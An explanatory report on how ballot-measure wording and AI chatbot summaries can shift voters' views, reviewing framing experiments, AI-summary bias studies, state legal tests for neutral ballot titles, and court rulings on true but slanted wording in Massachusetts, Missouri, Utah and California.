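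Simpler wording alone may raise support for a measure. The Journalist's Resource describes two laboratory experiments by Hillary Shulman and colleagues, with 240 registered voters in Ohio, in which people were more likely to support obscure measures written in common words. By that logic, a chatbot that puts a measure into plain language slightly raises support for it, even if the content is balanced. But Lucas reports that when Ballotpedia reviewed 800 real measures, those with more complex language were somewhat more likely to pass. Real measures with complex wording may differ in other ways, such as subject or sponsor, so the laboratory result is better evidence of the effect of wording alone, though the experiments were small.

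Framing sometimes has no measurable effect. In a 2022 online survey, researchers asked 1,444 residents of Cook County, Illinois, about rules that keep local police out of immigration enforcement. One group read that the rules were meant to encourage immigrants to cooperate with the police, another read that they were meant to show a commitment to inclusivity, and a third was given no purpose. Support was about the same in all three groups, although the survey was large enough to detect a fairly small difference. Journals are less likely to publish results like this one, so published experiments probably overstate how much framing usually matters.

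### A required sentence on Texas ballots

The best evidence from real elections comes from Texas. In 2019 the legislature required every school bond measure to carry the words "THIS IS A PROPERTY TAX INCREASE". Bonds for other local purposes, such as roads, were exempt. *Property Tax Salience and Public Good Investment* (Heller and Lyon, 2026) compares the two groups across 5,053 bond elections between 2012 and 2024.

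Their difference-in-differences method compares school bonds with city and other municipal bonds. After the law, the average "Yes" share fell from 60% to 54% for school bonds and rose from 79% to 80% for the others. If school bonds would otherwise have followed the same trend, the required sentence changed their "Yes" share by (54 − 60) − (80 − 79) = −7 points. The full calculation, which also adjusts for the month and year of each election, gives a drop of 7.5 points. The share of school bonds that passed fell by 9.1 points.

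The pandemic began just after the law took effect and may have changed how people felt about schools. To check for this effect, Heller and Lyon added North Carolina, where ballot language stayed the same from late 2013 to 2023 and school closures were roughly similar. The estimated loss grew slightly, to 8.4 points.

Almost all of the effect came from November elections, where the "Yes" share fell by 12.5 points and the passage rate by 22.8 points. There was no detectable change at other times of year. One explanation is that November brings out many people who know little about local bonds and rely on the ballot text. Another, which may also be true, is that voters in off-cycle elections tend to be older, and Texas shields homeowners aged 65 and over from increases in their school property taxes.

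Heller and Lyon then showed hypothetical school bonds to 737 American adults and 1,485 Texans. The required sentence lowered support by 9.6 points in the national group and 12.0 points in Texas. These survey effects were close to what happened in real November elections.

In the Texas survey, the sentence seems to have worked mainly through accessibility, by changing what people thought about. People who saw it were 16.2 points more likely to report thinking about property taxes, and more than 11 points less likely to report thinking about school buildings or classroom technology, which were the purposes of the bond. But the amount they expected the bond to cost them was no higher. In the national group, people who saw the sentence also thought about taxes more often, but they thought about the benefits no less often.

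Two further groups of Texans saw the sentence followed by an amount. When the cost was $1.10 a year for a $100,000 home, support was about the same as with no tax warning at all (1.6 points lower, which could be chance). When the cost was $110, support fell by 18.4 points. Drawing a straight line between these two results shows what cost would produce the 12-point drop that the bare sentence caused:

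cost = 1.10 + (11.95 − 1.58) ÷ (18.36 − 1.58) × (110 − 1.10) ≈ $68

Voters therefore treat the sentence without a figure as if it announced an increase of about $68 a year, though this estimate assumes a straight-line relationship that can't be tested with two points. The sentence is likely to help voters judge an expensive bond but mislead them about a cheap one, and adding a figure would fix this. A chatbot's summaries could have the same effect if they mentioned taxes for some measures but not others, and nobody requires the model to treat similar measures alike.

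### Campaigns and endorsements

Voters in a real election may also see advertisements, news stories and endorsements, which can weaken the effect of the official wording. Craig Burnett, a political scientist at Florida Atlantic University, tested this with a co-author in an experiment conducted in 2010 and published in 2015. About 6,100 people from a national panel read one of two descriptions of a measure on same-sex marriage, and one of two on public funding for abortion. The wording changed how people voted, even though the researchers had chosen these subjects because most people already have firm views on them. The effect was much smaller among participants who also saw which well-known interest groups supported or opposed each measure. An endorsement can work like a party label, letting voters who trust a group follow its advice without studying the text.

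In a smaller survey in 2012, the researchers also put a clearly visible link to the full measure just below the summary. Only 6% of participants clicked on it.

A similar test occurred in a real election in California in 2010, when Fresno County mistakenly printed the old ballot language for two propositions after courts had ordered changes. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* (Binder, Childers and Johnson, 2015) compares the county's results with those in the rest of the state. The wording affected the vote on Proposition 22, a little-noticed measure about how the state and local governments share tax revenue. It had no statistically significant effect on Proposition 23, which would have overturned the state's global warming law and attracted a vigorous campaign. The comparison depends on a single county, but the result agrees with Burnett's.

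Chong and Druckman found in experiments that opposing frames of about equal strength tend to cancel each other out when people see both. But campaign arguments aren't always equally effective. Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz surveyed 956 Massachusetts voters before the 2012 election and 1,000 American adults in 2013, and gave some of them a short argument for or against each of several measures. Arguments against a measure cut support by about 9 to 24 percentage points, while arguments in favor did little. On second-trimester abortion, for instance, the opposing argument raised opposition by nearly 10 points, and the supporting argument raised support by less than one. A summary that gives each side one sentence may still help the "No" side.

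Most measures get far less attention than Proposition 23 did. Jay Barth, Burnett and Janine Parry interviewed more than 1,500 Arkansas adults shortly before the 2014 and 2016 elections and estimated that only about one in four voters was aware of even one measure on the coming ballot, The Journalist's Resource reports. Supporters of Proposition 58 raised $5.7 million, while its opponents raised nothing and barely campaigned. Official wording has the most influence when a measure is local and obscure, which is also when voters have the best reason to ask a chatbot.

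A survey effect may also not appear in an election for other reasons. Many survey participants wouldn't vote, or would skip the question. Researchers tend to compare two sharply different wordings, while the real choice is often between two milder ones. Everyone in a state also usually sees the same ballot, so there is no comparison group. Burnett told Lucas that "we can never know" whether wording changed a particular result, though it would be safe to infer that it matters in a close election. In April 2026, for example, 51% of Virginia voters approved new congressional districts, which the ballot described as a way to "restore fairness". The Texas study can estimate an average effect only because it covers thousands of elections.

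### Experiments with AI summaries

Two large experiments have tested whether people's views shift after they read an AI summary. Neither used ballot measures.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) asked 1,912 Americans to read about a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 for courses on the histories of people of color. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Some of the prompts given to GPT-4o didn't mention politics, while others asked for a liberal or a conservative viewpoint. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely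 liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no viewpoint requested | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. A value of 0.14 is small. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random reader of the default AI summary would give a more liberal answer than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For the liberal summary, the figure is about 58%.

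All three differences were statistically significant. The difference for the default summary matters most here because nobody had asked the model to take a side, so it is evidence of latent slant, but it is also the least certain of the three. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default summary had no significant effect on any group. Smaller groups make an effect harder to detect, but a further statistical test gave moderate evidence that there was no effect within them. The liberal summary moved all three groups by similar amounts, while the conservative summary had a significant effect only on conservatives.

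The experiment also used Wikipedia as its baseline, which may not be neutral. GPT-4o's accounts left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but this would also happen if GPT-4o's accounts were balanced and Wikipedia's leaned conservative. That explanation is less likely because the researchers found a liberal framing in the model's default summaries of many similar events. GPT-4o was an old model by late 2026, and newer ones may lean less, more or in another direction.

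Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, studied the summaries that search engines place among their links. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Pages on the same topic had the same 12 results in random order, with four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary of those results by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

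The table shows how far each summary shifted people's views, in standard deviations, compared with people who saw no summary. Positive numbers mean a more favorable view of the product or practice.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| General attitude | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to use it | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Views on policy | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

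The summaries only repeated information already on the page, so new information can't explain the change in attitudes. People also spent about as long on pages with a summary as on pages without one. Selecting four of the twelve results and repeating them in a prominent box seems to have been enough to change attitudes, even with the opposing results just below. Putting the box at the top of the page instead of in the middle strengthened the effect of the harm summaries on attitudes but didn't change intentions or policy views.

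The row on policy is the most relevant to ballot measures, and its results are mixed. Only summaries of harms had a clear effect, which fits the finding that arguments against a measure work better than arguments for it. But the difference in strength between the effects of harm and benefit summaries wasn't statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Summaries of benefits influenced attitudes more among people who knew little about the topic, which is a reason for concern about obscure measures.

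Some of the material Xu and colleagues used was factually wrong, and they had to correct it for participants afterwards, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of true statements. They also didn't test a balanced summary, so their results show the effect of a deliberately one-sided summary compared with no summary. A search engine's usual summary would probably mention both benefits and harms.

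For comparison, AI models can shift voters' views when they openly argue a side. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature* in 2025, describes an experiment in which Massachusetts residents talked with an AI model that argued a side on a 2024 ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The conversations had large effects on support for the measure. In a similar experiment on that year's presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters toward her by about 4 points out of 100, more than traditional campaign advertisements typically do. The models relied mostly on facts and evidence, although some claims were inaccurate.

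This is the only one of the AI experiments that used a ballot measure, but the model's job was to change minds, and it could answer each person's objections. A summary is shorter and can't do that. But people who know a chatbot is arguing for one side can discount what it tells them, and someone who has asked for a neutral summary has less reason to.

### From opinion scales to votes

None of these experiments gave people an AI summary of a ballot measure and then recorded how they voted, but a rough calculation can suggest the scale of the effect. Suppose that opinions on a measure follow a bell curve, that everyone above a certain point votes "Yes", and that the vote would otherwise be tied. Moving every voter 0.14 standard deviations toward "Yes", the effect of GPT-4o's default summaries, would raise support from 50% to about 55.6%. A shift of 0.25, the effect of the benefit summaries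 on attitudes, would raise it to about 60%.

Those figures assume that everyone reads a summary. If one voter in ten did, and every summary leaned the same way, the first shift would add about 0.6 points to the statewide result, which would matter only in a very close race. If chatbots leaned in different directions, or if the same chatbot favored "Yes" on one measure and "No" on the next, much of the effect would cancel out across the ballot, but individual voters would still be misled.

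The calculation could be too high, because both experiments measured opinions right after people finished reading. A voter might consult a chatbot two weeks before the election, forget most of the answer and then see the official label in the voting booth. The calculation could also be too low, because history summaries can influence views on present-day policy only indirectly, while a summary of a ballot measure describes what the voter has to decide. The Pennsylvania and California experiments found gaps of 19 and 38 points when the text left out existing law. An AI summary with the same omission might have an effect closer to those gaps than to any effect in the history experiment.

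## The legal standards for a neutral ballot title

Officials wrote the ballot texts in Pennsylvania and California. State constitutions and statutes require such texts to be neutral, and courts decide case by case what that means. Their rulings provide working definitions of neutrality, tested on real wording in disputes between parties with a stake in the outcome.

### What six states require

| State | Who writes the text | Main test | Length |
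|---|---|---|---|
| California | Attorney general | A true and impartial statement, neither an argument nor likely to create prejudice | 100 words; 75 for the ballot label |
| Massachusetts | Attorney general | A "fair, concise summary" | "Concise" |
| Missouri | Secretary of state, or the legislature for its own measures | Not argumentative or prejudicial; open to challenge as "insufficient or unfair" | 100 words; 50 for the legislature's measures |
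| Ohio | Ballot board | Must not "mislead, deceive, or defraud" | No figure in the constitution |
| Florida | Sponsors, for citizen initiatives | A clear, unambiguous statement of the chief purpose | 75 words; 15 for the title |
| Arkansas | Sponsors, with the attorney general's approval | Impartial and free from misleading tendencies | An eighth-grade reading limit, which a court has blocked |

*Section 9051* of the California Elections Code (2023) requires the attorney general to give a "true and impartial statement of the purpose of the measure" in wording that is neither an argument nor likely to create prejudice. A text can therefore break the rule through its likely effect on voters, even if it makes no argument. *Section 9203* applies the same test to city attorneys, who have up to 500 words to describe a city initiative.

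Article 48 of the Massachusetts Constitution requires little more than that a ballot summary be fair and concise, and the state's highest court has explained what that means. In *Finfer vs. Attorney General*, Justice Georges (2026) repeated the court's 1951 definition that a fair summary may not be "partisan, colored, argumentative, or in any way one sided". The summary must also give voters an intelligent idea of the measure's main outlines.

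Missouri's statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, calls for a question that is neither "intentionally argumentative" nor likely to create prejudice. In *Mary Anne Sedey v. Missouri Secretary of State John R. Ashcroft* (2020), the Missouri Court of Appeals took "insufficient" to mean inadequate and "unfair" to mean "marked by injustice, partiality, or deception". In 2026, the Missouri House considered a bill to double the 50-word limit on the legislature's own measures.

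Ohio's ballot board consists of the secretary of state and four other members, at most two of them from the same party. Under *Article XVI, Section 1* of the Ohio Constitution, the board's wording must identify the substance of the proposal, and it is valid unless it would mislead, deceive or defraud voters. The secretary of state writes the title above that wording, which must meet a different standard set by a statute that closely resembles California's.

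*101.161 Referenda; ballots* (2026), in the Florida Statutes, requires "clear and unambiguous language", and the 2021 edition published by the Florida Senate calls for an explanation of the measure's "chief purpose". Neither phrase refers to impartiality. Florida's supreme court has added, in an opinion available on FindLaw, that the ballot must be fair and give voters enough information to decide intelligently.

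Colorado, where a title board drafts ballot titles, prescribes some of their content. According to Ballotpedia, a 2021 law requires set wording for initiatives that raise or cut tax revenue, including a list of public programs that could be affected. Since 2022, the titles of income tax initiatives must also show how the change would affect people at different income levels. Such rules shift some choices about wording from the drafter to the legislature. Texas's compulsory sentence about property taxes shows how much the legislature's wording can matter.

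### Accuracy, completeness, argument, clarity and length

Most of these tests combine the same five requirements but give them different weight. Accuracy is the least controversial, but courts can read it broadly. In *Finfer*, the Massachusetts attorney general wrote that an initiative would lower tax rates on interest and dividends and on income "other than interest, dividends or capital gain income". The initiative would also have lowered the rate on most long-term capital gains, because existing law ties that rate to the one for wages. Read literally, the summary didn't address whether the capital gains rate would change. The court held that a reasonable voter would take "other than" to mean that it wouldn't, and treated the sentence as a misstatement. The accuracy requirement in Massachusetts can therefore cover what a summary implies without stating, which Grice called implicature.

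A complete title covers the material points. Arkansas has the most demanding standard. Its supreme court says a title "cannot omit material information that would give the voters serious ground for reflection", as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas in *League of Women Voters of Arkansas v. Jester* (2025). In Missouri, a summary should reflect a measure's "legal and probable effects". Ohio's standard is less demanding. In *State ex rel. One Person One Vote v. Ohio Ballot Board* (2023), the Supreme Court of Ohio said it had never required ballot language to describe current law. Under that rule, Pennsylvania's question about judges retiring at 75 would probably have been acceptable without mentioning the existing limit of 70.

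The rules against argument mostly apply to loaded words, and judges allow many of them. Ohio's court voted four to three to allow the phrase "elevating the standards" because it was accurate. Missouri's appeals court accepted the word "wrong" for a polling place because in context it clearly meant "incorrect". The same Missouri court called the secretary of state's intent "wholly irrelevant", even though the statute refers to "intentionally argumentative" language. In practice, the court judges the text, as it would under a definition based on the effect on readers.

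A ballot title's clarity usually depends on plain English, and its length can be counted. Both are easier to check than its fairness, but meeting either requirement can make the title less fair.

### When the parts conflict

Massachusetts originally required a full "description" of each initiative. According to Georges, this produced long and cumbersome statements, so voters amended the constitution to require a concise summary. They gave up some completeness to get a text that people might read.

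California's limit is tighter because the 75-word ballot label has to include a summary of the measure's fiscal impact. In 2024 the label for Proposition 5 said that certain local bonds could pass with 55% of the vote, but it left out the existing two-thirds requirement. A trial judge ordered the attorney general to add it. The California Court of Appeal, in *Bonta v. Superior Court of Sacramento County* (2024), reversed the order because the label was accurate and the longer official summary gave the old threshold. The word limit was also part of its reason for leaving the attorney general's wording alone. The appeal court counted 68 words in the label, 35 of them written by the attorney general. The trial judge had counted 65 and thought there was room for the addition.

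In Alaska, the ballot text can be longer when a measure has more sections. Boldt (2023), in *Direct Democracy in the States*, reports that an initiative there gets an average of 50 words per section. Alaska also has a readability rule, but a violation is not grounds for a court to stop an election.

The Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 602* (2025) barred the attorney general from certifying a ballot title that scored above eighth grade on the Flesch-Kincaid formula. The state argued in court that this would protect voters from titles that are "technically true" but confusing or misleading. The formula can't detect that fault, and the limit rules out a lot of legal vocabulary. The First Amendment scores 9.6, and a title whose words average two syllables scores at least 0.39 × 1 + 11.8 × 2 − 15.59 = 8.4, even if every sentence is one word long.

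Jennifer Standerfer, a lawyer drafting a measure for the group Protect AR Rights, said in a court declaration that she couldn't meet both Arkansas's eighth-grade reading limit and its ban on material omissions (Standerfer, 2025). The attorney general rejected two of her titles for their reading level. He then edited a third from grade 9.2 to 8.9, counted that as eighth grade and certified it, but warned that the proposal might still lose a challenge to its title. The federal court expected sponsors to respond with very long titles made of very short sentences. The title of an earlier Arkansas referendum, on an education law of more than 100 pages, ran to over 8,000 words.

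The legislature exempted its own proposals from the limit, and the title of one it has referred to the next election scores 19.6. The court provisionally blocked the limit in November 2025 (News From The States, *Judge issues injunction against Arkansas direct democracy laws*), and the injunction was still in force the following July (Grajeda, *Federal judge rules Arkansas initiative restrictions unconstitutional*, 2026). In August, a federal judge permanently blocked Arkansas laws restricting direct democracy, and the state said it would appeal (Grajeda, *Federal judge permanently blocks Arkansas laws restricting direct democracy process*, 2026).

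### Deference to the drafter

Most courts will uphold a title even if a fairer one is possible. In California, the attorney general has "considerable latitude", and a challenger needs clear and convincing proof that the text is false, misleading or contrary to the Elections Code. *Section 9106* of that code sets the same standard for county measures. Challengers in Ohio need the same level of proof that the board abused its discretion or disregarded the law. Florida's court removes an initiative only if it is "clearly and conclusively defective", according to an opinion on FindLaw. Massachusetts gives its attorney general some deference, though this "is not abdication" according to Georges, while Arkansas's supreme court gives no deference.

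A ballot title that survives a lawsuit may still be slanted, because the ruling shows only that the challenger didn't prove enough. Official wording therefore may not be a neutral baseline for judging a chatbot.

Missouri officials and judges are now fighting over how much courts should defer to officials' ballot language. KCUR's *Missouri courts keep rewriting 'unfair' ballot language* (2026) reports that courts have rejected or rewritten the first version in every challenge to Secretary of State Denny Hoskins's ballot language that has reached a ruling. Attorney General Catherine Hanaway accuses the appeals court of ignoring its duty to defer, and says that elected officials have a right to emphasize what they consider most important. If courts accepted that argument, they could still correct false statements and loaded words, but officeholders would be free to emphasize facts selectively.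 Republican trial judges ordered some of the rewrites, and Hoskins's own lawyers conceded that one of the summaries was argumentative, so his losses don't prove that judges have overreached.

### Rewriting, removal and a new vote

A Missouri judge who finds a ballot summary unfair can write a new one, which state law requires the court to certify to the secretary of state (FindLaw). A 2025 law would have given the secretary three attempts at a revision first, but Missouri's supreme court struck it down in January 2026, KCUR (2026) reported. The court did so because lawmakers had added an unrelated provision to the bill, according to Missourinet (2026). In Ohio, the court instead sends the text back to the board or the secretary of state with instructions.

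A flawed summary can't be corrected this way in Massachusetts. The summary appears at the top of every signature form, and more than 85,000 people had already signed the tax initiative's forms. Georges and the other justices therefore refused to allow a new summary and kept the initiative off the 2026 ballot.

These remedies place the consequences of a bad text on different people. In Florida the sponsors write the summary and lose their initiative if it's defective, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. In Massachusetts the sponsors bear the consequences of the attorney general's mistake. A Missouri official who opposes a measure risks very little by writing a slanted summary, because the usual consequence is that a court replaces it, as Derek Clinger of the University of Wisconsin's State Democracy Research Initiative pointed out in a Missouri Independent story republished by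 KCUR. The measure's campaign may lose months before the court does so.

Courts can sometimes act after the vote. Armstrong Teasdale's *How Missouri Senate Bill 22 Changes Lawsuits About Ballot Measures*, a law firm's briefing, cites a 2024 Missouri ruling that voters may contest a measure's passage because of a defective ballot title. The court ordered a new election on a police-funding amendment that voters approved in 2022. The amendment's ballot title, reproduced by State Court Report, said that state and local governments expected no additional costs. In Ohio, by contrast, the constitution doesn't allow a faulty explanation or argument to invalidate the result when the legislature proposed the amendment.

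### The two summaries of the city measure

Summary A of the invented city measure lists only the benefits, and Summary B lists only the drawbacks. Both are accurate if a judge looks only at what they state. A challenger in Massachusetts could still argue that mentioning a tax exemption but not a tax increase misleads in the same way as the phrase "other than". This argument would be harder to win than the one in *Finfer*, because the court there distinguished a misstatement from a mere omission.

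Summary A would probably fail the completeness tests in Arkansas and Missouri because it omits the tax increase, which is an obvious ground for reflection. In June 2026 Missouri's appeals court rejected a summary of a tax amendment partly because it didn't make clear that the legislature would gain wider power to tax sales. Summary B has more trouble under tests that refer to a measure's purpose, such as California's and Florida's, because it doesn't say what the money is for. A narrow reading of a purpose test favors supporters, since it treats shelters as a purpose of the measure and the tax as only the means of paying for them.

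Neither summary contains a loaded word, so a rule against argument would cover them only if it applied to more than vocabulary. The Massachusetts phrase "in any way one sided" is broad enough to cover both.

A misleading summary can meet a reading-level limit just by using shorter sentences. Summary A is a single 21-word sentence that scores about grade 10.6, too high for Arkansas. Splitting it into two sentences, with "It would" added before "exempt", lowers the score to about 6.3, so it passes even though it still omits the tax increase.

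Word limits don't do much to excuse what either text omits. Together, the two texts cover all six provisions in 58 words, and a city attorney is allowed 500. A statewide proposition in California gets 75 words, including the fiscal summary. A fiscal summary as long as Proposition 5's would take 33 of those and leave 42, so some provisions would have to be cut. The 24-word simplification given earlier, which names the tax, its purpose and the end of the levy, would still fit. The fiscal summary would probably mention the tax too. It comes from the legislature's budget analyst, so California voters get an account of the cost from a second author even if the attorney general leaves it out, while a chatbot's reader usually gets only the chatbot's account.

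### Whom the rules bind

All these duties fall on an attorney general, a secretary of state, a board, or a sponsor who wants a place on the ballot. They don't cover newspapers, campaign leaflets or chatbots. A voter who thinks an AI summary is one-sided can't use these procedures to have a judge correct it. A state that tried to extend its ballot-title test to private summaries would face a serious First Amendment challenge, since federal courts treat discussion of ballot measures as core political speech.

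If an official used a language model to draft a ballot title, the usual test would still apply, because it concerns the words that voters see. The official who certifies those words would remain responsible for them. In Missouri, where intent is irrelevant, a court wouldn't need to ask why the model had left out a tax increase.

Whether courts would defer to a title drafted by a model is less certain. California courts defer because the attorney general exercises "judgment and discretion" in choosing a measure's chief points, and Massachusetts courts defer because the attorney general must form "her own understanding" of what the measure does. A challenger could argue that an official who signed a model's draft without studying the measure had done neither and deserved no deference. An official who checked the draft against the full text would have a good answer to that argument. An unnoticed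 error would matter most in Massachusetts, where it could keep the sponsors' measure off the ballot.

### Federal rules for AI that the government buys

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, sets neutrality rules for large language models, but only for those the federal government buys. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Its "ideological neutrality" principle requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into their answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing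 the system.

The Office of Management and Budget turned the principles into contract requirements in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must at least supply an acceptable-use policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including bias test results. The guidance relies mainly on disclosure and sets no limit on slant.

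Compared with the ballot-title tests, the order is strong on accuracy and argument but weak on completeness. It has no equivalent of Arkansas's ban on material omissions, so a model that produced Summary A could satisfy the truth-seeking principle on a literal reading. The ban on built-in judgments also depends on the developer's intent, so it is poorly suited to latent slant, which can arise unintentionally. The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which illustrates bias from only one side of politics.

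The order applies to executive agencies, not to state election offices or the Congressional Research Service, which belongs to the legislative branch. It also gives voters no rights over the chatbots they use. Those chatbots may run on the same models that agencies buy, so a vendor's changes for the government could reach the public, but no rule requires that. A state election office that wanted a stricter standard for a summarizing tool would have to write it into its own contract.

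## How courts have judged wording that is true but slanted

A rule that a ballot title must be "impartial" or "fair" doesn't settle whether a particular verb is acceptable, so judges have had to decide. In each dispute below, the drafters could defend their wording as accurate. Courts rejected some wording from both Democrats and Republicans, and allowed some from both.

| Dispute | Who wrote or approved the wording | What critics objected to | What courts did |
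|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts income tax, 2026 | Attorney general (Democrat) | It implied that the tax on capital gains wouldn't change | Rejected it |
| Missouri abortion measure, 2025–26 | Secretary of state (Republican) | It didn't mention the repeal of a 2024 amendment | Rejected and rewrote it |
| Utah Amendment D, 2024 | Legislative leaders (Republican) | It didn't explain a new power for the legislature | Rejected it |
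| California Proposition 39, 2026 | Attorney general (Democrat) | "Prohibits citizens from voting" | Upheld it |
| California gas tax repeal, 2017 | Attorney general (Democrat) | It avoided the word "tax" | Upheld it on appeal |
| Ohio Issue 1, 2024 | Ballot board (Republican majority) | "Required to gerrymander" | Upheld most of it |
| Virginia redistricting, 2026 | Legislature (Democratic majority) | "Restore fairness" | Let the vote go ahead |

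### A tax cut that depended on another law

Massachusetts divides personal income into three parts. Part A includes interest and dividends, Part C is long-term capital gains (the profit on assets held for more than a year), and Part B is everything else, such as wages. The initiative in *Finfer* would have lowered the rates on Part B and on interest and dividends from 5% to 4% by 2029. It did not change the paragraph on long-term gains, but that paragraph applies the Part B rate to most of them. The tax on a taxable long-term gain of $100,000 would therefore have fallen from $5,000 to $4,000.

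Attorney General Andrea Campbell's phrase "other than interest, dividends or capital gain income" works as a definition of Part B. But, as eight voters complained in their lawsuit, it also implied that the tax on capital gains wouldn't change.

Campbell replied that the summary had at most left out an "ancillary follow-on effect". The sponsors argued, more cleverly, that if "other than" put capital gains outside the tax cut, it would also put interest and dividends outside it, yet the same sentence had just listed those as part of the cut. Readers would therefore understand the phrase as the name of a tax category. But the sentence corrects only the impression about interest and dividends, not the one about capital gains. Georges held that the summary had misstated what the initiative would do when it translated technical categories into ordinary language.

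In Massachusetts, a mistake invalidates a summary only if it is significantly misleading and likely to influence voters. Even then, the court may excuse it if other material would correct the misunderstanding. In 1981 the court excused an error that had only local effects, partly because the measure itself addressed the point. In *Finfer*, no other material would have corrected the mistake. Neither the initiative nor the official one-sentence explanations of a "Yes" and a "No" vote mentioned capital gains. The sponsors also conceded that the tax matters to "many people selling a home", as well as to the very wealthy. Lucas reports that the ruling removed a measure that had 66% support in a poll.

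### What the measure's text can't tell a summarizer

A chatbot that had only the text of this initiative could easily make Campbell's mistake. The text uses the term "Part B taxable income" without defining it. To put that into plain English, the model would have to find the definition elsewhere or recall it from training, and the obvious paraphrase is the one Campbell used. Comparing the summary with the initiative wouldn't expose the mistake, because the initiative doesn't mention capital gains.

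"The source" in the earlier definition of a misleading summary must therefore include the laws that a measure changes and any other provisions that depend on them. In this case, someone could have found the link by searching the tax code for references to the Part B rate.

A summarizer without access to current law would be safer writing "income such as wages and salaries" than using "other than", because "such as" gives examples without seeming to exclude anything. Georges's reasoning makes that version easier to defend, since an attorney general doesn't have to cover every consequence of a measure but has to be accurate about those she does cover. This makes leaving out capital gains the safest choice for a drafter, even though readers would learn nothing about them. A chatbot could do better by adding that it had read only the initiative and that other tax rates might depend on the ones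 it changes.

### Leaving out the main change

In 2024, Missouri voters added abortion rights to the state constitution. Republican legislators then proposed a measure to repeal that amendment, restrict some abortions and ban gender transition surgeries for minors. Secretary of State Denny Hoskins approved ballot language that omitted the repeal. A state court found the language insufficient for that reason, and the Missouri Court of Appeals agreed and rewrote it, according to Lucas.

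If the wording doesn't mention the repeal, a voter could think the measure only sets new limits within the 2024 amendment. Someone who had supported that amendment might then vote to undo it by accident. California's Proposition 58 label similarly didn't mention that the measure would repeal most of an earlier one.

A model given the full text of a repeal wouldn't necessarily do better. Repeal clauses usually identify a provision by its section number. The model would have to look up what that section protects, find that voters had approved it two years earlier, and then give these facts more weight than most of the new provisions.

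Utah's Amendment D would have let the legislature amend or repeal any law that voters passed by initiative. Republican legislative leaders wrote a ballot question asking whether to "strengthen the initiative process", partly by "clarifying" the ability of voters and legislators to amend laws. The question also mentioned a ban on foreign influence and a longer period for collecting signatures on referendums. Opponents objected that a voter could read the question without learning that the legislature would gain power over initiatives, and a trial judge agreed. In September 2024 Utah's supreme court upheld the decision because the question didn't present the amendment clearly enough for voters to express their will. The legislature had also failed to publish the amendment in newspapers as the constitution required. Amendment D still appeared on printed ballots, but officials didn't count the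 votes.

"Clarifying" has much the same effect as "other than" in Massachusetts. It suggests that the legislature already had the power and that the amendment would only make the wording clearer.

By contrast, California's courts accepted the label for Proposition 5, which left out the existing two-thirds rule for approving local bonds. The Court of Appeal thought the word "allows" was enough to show voters that they would be relaxing the rules. It is reasonable to treat the two cases differently, because a reader of the Proposition 5 label could tell which way the law would change, though not by how much. A reader in Utah could easily have mistakenly thought that the amendment made initiatives stronger.

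### "Prohibits citizens from voting"

In September 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta gave the Proposition 39 petition a title about "additional" identification requirements. In July 2026, although the measure had not changed, he certified a harsher ballot title that began, in bold capitals, "Prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification". The campaign for the measure asked a court to restore the old wording.

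Californians for Voter ID's *Verified Petition for Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) argued that the measure didn't stop anyone from voting and only determined which ballots officials would count. Judge Jennifer Rockwell of the Sacramento County Superior Court rejected this argument in *Californians for Voter ID, Yes on 39, et al. vs Weber* (2026). Rockwell reasoned convincingly that a person whose ballot doesn't count hasn't chosen anything, and that courts have long treated the right to vote as including the right to have the vote counted.

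The claim about presenting identification is harder to defend for people who vote by mail. About 13 million of California's 16 million voters used a mail ballot in November 2024, according to the California Secretary of State's voter guide, *Prohibits Citizens from Voting Unless They Present Government-Issued Identification*. Under Proposition 39, mail voters would have chosen a form of identification for their registration record and then written the last four digits of its number on the ballot envelope, without having to show anyone a card.

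Rockwell answered that the number is itself a form of government-issued identification, and that the voter would already have presented a document to an election official so that the number could be checked. The second answer doesn't fit well with the voter guide, which explains that people can register online and establish their identity with a driver's license number or the last four digits of a Social Security number. Officials can compare such a number with government records without seeing a card.

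The sentence is literally true of people who vote in person. It is true of postal voters only if writing four digits on an envelope counts as presenting identification, and most people would not use the phrase that way. A postal voter who read only the title could easily think they had to show a card or send a copy. The next sentence of the ballot label mentions the four digits, so a careful reader would probably understand the requirement.

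Bonta's label was 61 words and the limit is 75, so he had room for a better opening. He could have written "Requires voters to show government-issued identification in person or write four digits of an ID number on mail ballot envelopes". With the rest unchanged, the label would have been 72 words.

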